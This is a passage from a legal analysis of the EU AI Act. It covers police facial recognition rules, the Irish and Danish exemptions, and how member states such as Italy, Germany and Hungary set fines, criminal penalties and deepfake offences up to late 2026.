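The Act also does not ban police from running facial recognition on recordings, and Article 26(10) sets looser conditions for this than Article 5. When investigators search for a particular suspect or convicted person, they must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. It can come from an administrative authority whose decisions courts can review, and the Act does not expressly require that authority to be independent. Investigators need no authorisation to identify a potential suspect for the first time, if they rely on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. They may never use the technology in an untargeted way, without a link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person.

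The boundary between real-time and later identification matters because the rules for each differ so much. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) contrasts live capture and comparison with the later analysis of recordings. A system with a short delay still counts as real-time, because the Act's definition includes limited delays to prevent circumvention. Recital 95 states that the police must not use the looser rules on later identification to get round the ban.

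Article 26(10) explicitly allows stricter national laws on post-remote biometric identification, so a state could require a judge's approval in every case or ban the practice. EDRi's guide claims that the police may use these systems only after their state has adapted its law to the Act, but Article 26(10) contains no such condition. The police do generally need a basis in national law, but that requirement comes from the EU's 2016 directive on data protection in law enforcement.

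The Omnibus delay also covers Article 26(10), so for now data protection law is the main EU restriction on such searches. That law can be effective. *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition*, from epicenter.works, describes a case in which the police compared a protest photo with a database of more than 600,000 faces and investigated an innocent person. The authority ruled that the police had acted unlawfully.

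### Ireland and Denmark

Protocols to the EU treaties limit how far rules based on Article 16 TFEU bind Ireland and Denmark in police and criminal justice work. These rules include the Act's restrictions on police use of biometric identification. Recital 40 therefore exempts Ireland from Article 5(1)(h), Article 5(2) to (6) and Article 26(10) where it has not joined the EU rules on police or judicial cooperation that would require it to comply. Recital 41 exempts Denmark from the same provisions.

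Where the exemptions apply, the two states could authorise real-time identification for purposes other than the three in Article 5, or without prior approval of each use. They have no exemption from the Act's rules for providers or for private companies that use biometric systems.

### What states had done by late 2026

*Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk* (McConvey, 2026) reported on 1 October that Italy had deployed real-time facial recognition, two months after *KI-Gesetz der EU* (Euronews, 2026) covered a political dispute there over facial recognition. Under Article 5(5), an Italian law must specify the permitted purposes and offences, and an independent authority must approve each use. Deployment alone does not prove that Italy has met these requirements.

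Germany was moving in the same direction. On 8 July, The Munich Eye's *German Federal Police Granted Expanded Surveillance Powers with New Legislation* reported that the Bundestag's interior committee had approved a federal police bill allowing AI-based real-time surveillance. Despite the headline, the bill still had to go through its final debate. In 2024 EDRi had named Germany and Austria as the states most likely to ban the technology completely. Austria's government had objected during the negotiations that the Act's exceptions were too far-reaching, but this did not amount to a national ban.

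The limits of Article 5 could matter most in Hungary. In March 2025 its parliament allowed the police to use facial recognition to identify people who attend banned assemblies, a measure widely understood as aimed at Budapest Pride. Attending a banned assembly is a petty offence that is not listed in Annex II and carries far less than a four-year sentence, so no national law could authorise real-time identification for it. If the police work from recordings, they will have to meet only the weaker conditions of Article 26(10), which apply from December 2027.

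## What states decide about penalties

Article 99 requires every member state to set penalties for breaches of the AI Act and notify the Commission of them. The clauses on workers and biometric identification, by contrast, let states choose whether to legislate.

In 2026 the European Parliament and Council reworded Article 99 so that national rules on penalties must cover "any infringement" by operators, the Act's term for providers, deployers, importers and others in the supply chain. States therefore choose the penalties for breaching the Act's duties, but Article 99 gives them no power to add duties. For example, a state may fine a company that has done nothing to support its staff's AI literacy. Article 99 would not cover fines for every company whose staff had not passed a twenty-hour course, because the state would have created that duty itself.

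According to noze's *Italian AI Act decrees* (2026), the Italian government approved a rule in August that makes a dismissal void if an automated system alone decided it. This goes beyond what the AI Act requires of employers, so Italy has to rely on Article 2(11), the clause on worker protection.

### The fine ceilings

The Act requires penalties to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, a standard formula in EU law. It also caps fines for the main types of breach, with each cap given as a sum and as a percentage of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year. The amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII* has three levels: €35 million or 7% for prohibited practices, €15 million or 3% for breaches of other listed duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The middle level covers most duties of providers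 and deployers of high-risk systems, as well as the transparency duties in Article 50.

For large companies, the maximum fine is the higher of the two figures. A firm with a turnover of €2 billion that engages in a prohibited practice risks a fine of up to €140 million, because 7% of its turnover is more than €35 million. For small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), the maximum is the lower figure, so a firm with a turnover of €10 million risks at most €700,000.

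The Omnibus extended part of this relief to small mid-caps, companies that are too large to count as SMEs but have fewer than 750 employees. They get the lower figure for the two lesser types of breach but not for prohibited practices.

| Type of breach | Large firm, €2 billion turnover | Small mid-cap, €100 million turnover | SME, €10 million turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | €140 million | €35 million | €0.7 million |
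| Other listed duties | €60 million | €3 million | €0.3 million |
| Misleading information | €20 million | €1 million | €0.1 million |

The maximum fine rises steeply when a company outgrows SME status. An SME with a turnover of €50 million faces a maximum of €3.5 million for a prohibited practice. Once it employs too many people to count as an SME, the maximum is €35 million, even if its turnover is the same. The Omnibus was supposed to ease this transition, but the legislature evidently did not want to do so for the practices it considers worst.

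These figures are maximums. Article 99(7) requires whoever sets a fine to consider the circumstances of the case, including the gravity and duration of the breach, whether it was intentional, and what the company did to limit the harm. A national rule that set one fixed fine per breach would be hard to reconcile with this requirement.

### Who fines, and whom

States may add warnings and non-monetary measures to fines. They also decide who imposes the fines. Article 99(9) allows courts or other bodies to do so, as long as the effect is equivalent. The GDPR has a similar clause because the legal systems of Denmark and Estonia did not allow the administrative fines it provides for.

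Germany's implementing law, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), has regulators impose the fines. The market surveillance authorities and the bodies that oversee product certifiers each do so in their own field. If a case reaches the public prosecutor, the prosecutor can drop it only with the consent of the authority that issued the fine. The law also sets aside Germany's general rules on the size of fines because, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026), Germany regards Article 99 of the AI Act as having settled the matter. German courts have used those general rules to reduce fines for companies with a good compliance system, and the law firm sees it as an open question whether they still can. Article 99(7) probably leaves room for the same result, since it mentions the technical and organisational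 measures a company has taken.

Article 99(8) requires each state to set rules on "to what extent" authorities may fine public bodies. Germany does not allow such fines at all. Simmons & Simmons doubt that this is allowed. The corresponding clause of the GDPR lets states decide "whether and to what extent" to fine public bodies, so the shorter wording in the AI Act arguably leaves them a choice only about the amount. This argument is good but not conclusive, because "to what extent" can also include "not at all". The exemption matters in practice because police forces, schools and welfare offices are among the main users of high-risk systems. German regulators can still order a public body to comply, although they must normally let the body's own supervisory authority comment first.

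### Duties without a listed fine

The Act lists no fine for breaches of some of its duties. The list omitted AI literacy in 2024 and still does after the 2026 amendments. It also omits the fundamental rights impact assessment that Article 27 requires of certain deployers and the right under Article 86 to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk AI. States have the most freedom over penalties for these duties because they set the amounts themselves within the general formula.

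Germany caps fines for such breaches at €50,000. Its list includes failing to carry out an impact assessment, failing to explain a decision, and withholding certain information from authorities. A bank that skipped the assessment for its credit-scoring software would risk a €50,000 fine, which may not deter a large bank. Ignoring the provider's instructions for the same software could cost it €15 million or 3% of its turnover. Many of the other deployers that must carry out an assessment are public bodies, which Germany does not fine.

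AI literacy is not on the German list either. The omission is harder to defend now that Article 99(1) refers to any infringement. Germany could reply that the article covers "penalties and other enforcement measures", and that its regulators can order a company to correct an infringement. The EU legislature gives this argument some support in recital 8 of the Omnibus, where it describes strict literacy obligations as a burden, particularly for smaller companies, and calls literacy a priority "regardless of regulatory obligations and potential sanctions". Member states can still fine companies for neglecting literacy.

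### Fines that only the Commission can impose

National penalty laws do not apply to providers of general-purpose AI models in that capacity, because only the Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on these models, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes. Article 101, which Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII* places alongside the national penalty rules, lets the Commission fine these providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The article sets no lower maximum for small companies. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million could in theory be fined up to €15 million for a breach concerning its model, but only up to €0.3 million for a breach of the listed duties concerning an ordinary AI system. The Commission must still keep the fine proportionate.

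The Omnibus also gave the AI Office power to fine providers of the AI systems that it alone now supervises, such as those built on the provider's own model. The Office uses the ceilings in Article 99, but under the new Article 75c, the ceiling of €15 million or 3% of turnover applies to a breach of any applicable provision, including duties missing from Article 99's list. For example, a company that neglects AI literacy risks a fine up to that ceiling from the AI Office if it built its chatbot on its own model. A German competitor with a similar chatbot built on someone else's model risks no fine under German law for the same neglect.

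The AI Office can also impose periodic payments of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day that a company fails to comply with certain decisions. Its fines go into the EU budget. National parliaments have no say over any of this, although other companies that use these systems remain under national supervision.

### Criminal penalties

A state may make a breach of the Act a crime, provided that the punishment is proportionate. Article 99(1) has an open-ended list of penalties, which mentions fines, warnings and non-monetary measures but not prison. According to recital 15 of the Omnibus, the penalties states adopt under this article may be criminal.

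NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026) reports that Italy's Legislative Decree 160/2026 changed the country's criminal code from 30 September. According to noze, a new Article 437-bis punishes people who fail to adopt the required security measures for high-risk systems or who unlawfully alter such systems. In the June draft, failing to adopt technical or human oversight measures was punishable by one to five years in prison if it put someone's life or safety in concrete danger, and two to eight years if it endangered public safety or state security. The government revised the decree over the summer, so the final ranges may differ.

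Whether Article 99 covers this offence depends on which measures Italian courts consider "required". If the courts require only the measures in the AI Act, the offence penalises breaches of the Act. If they demanded additional safeguards, the offence would create a new duty for high-risk systems, which the Act's full harmonisation rules out. Under the first reading, prosecutors could hardly use a failure to adopt measures against anyone before December 2027, when the earliest of the postponed requirements take effect.

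Under recital 15, states that punish breaches of the new bans on intimate images and child sexual abuse material must respect *ne bis in idem*, the rule in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights against trying or punishing someone twice for the same offence. A state can't avoid the rule by calling one of the penalties administrative, because the Court of Justice also considers the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty. A fine that can reach €35 million would very likely count as criminal.

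The rule applies only when the same person is pursued for the same facts, so fining a company does not prevent the prosecution of its director. In the bpost case of 2022, the Court also accepted that two sets of proceedings can be justified if clear rules make this foreseeable, the authorities coordinate, and the combined penalties are no harsher than the seriousness of the conduct warrants. Article 99(7) similarly requires authorities to take account of fines already imposed for the same activity under other laws.

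### Italy's deepfake offence

Member states can also create criminal offences independently of the Act. Italy's Law 132/2025, published in September 2025, added an offence of spreading deepfakes to the criminal code (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025). It covers causing someone unjust harm by distributing, without their consent, images, videos or voices that AI has falsified or altered and that could deceive people into thinking they are genuine. The sentence is one to five years in prison.

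Italy did not need Article 99 to create this offence, because the offence does not depend on a breach of the AI Act. A man who posts a fake video of his former partner in a private quarrel can go to prison under Italian law, although he is not a deployer under the Act, which excludes personal, non-professional use. The offence also covers material outside the Act's new bans, such as a fake recording of a business rival admitting to fraud. Conversely, a company that sells an app for undressing people in photographs breaches the Act even if no customer publishes an image.

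A fine under the AI Act and a national criminal charge can overlap. Suppose a professional photographer uses AI to make a realistic nude image of a client without her consent, then publishes it. Making the image breaches Article 5 of the AI Act, and publishing it may be a crime in Italy. If a regulator fined him and a prosecutor then charged him, a court would have to decide whether both cases concerned the same facts. He would argue that making and publishing the image were one continuous course of conduct. The prosecutor would answer that the fine was for creating the image and the charge is for spreading it. That argument is reasonable if some time passed between the two acts, but weaker if he posted the image at once.

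### Late national laws

States had to lay down their penalty rules by 2 August 2025, according to Cullen International's *National implementation of the EU AI Act* (2026). Germany's law took effect almost a year late, on 29 July 2026, after the Bundestag adopted it on 11 June and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, approved it on 10 July. Italy's Legislative Decree 179/2026, which adapts Italian law to the Act, entered into force later still, on 23 October 2026, according to Studio Cataldi's *L’attuazione italiana dell’AI Act*.

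At least these two states had adopted implementing laws by late 2026, but the total for all 27 is uncertain. Cullen International's survey, last updated in April 2026, covers 19 countries but includes proposed laws as well as adopted ones, so 19 can't be taken as the total.

Companies' duties follow directly from the Act, so they apply even if a member state passes its penalty law late, but the delay affects what authorities can punish afterwards. The EU Charter forbids retroactive criminal penalties, so Germany can't use its new €50,000 fines for conduct before 29 July 2026. It is less clear whether German regulators could fine a company for a prohibited practice that ended before that date, because the Act's own maximum fines had applied since August 2025 but German law had not yet given any authority the power to impose them.
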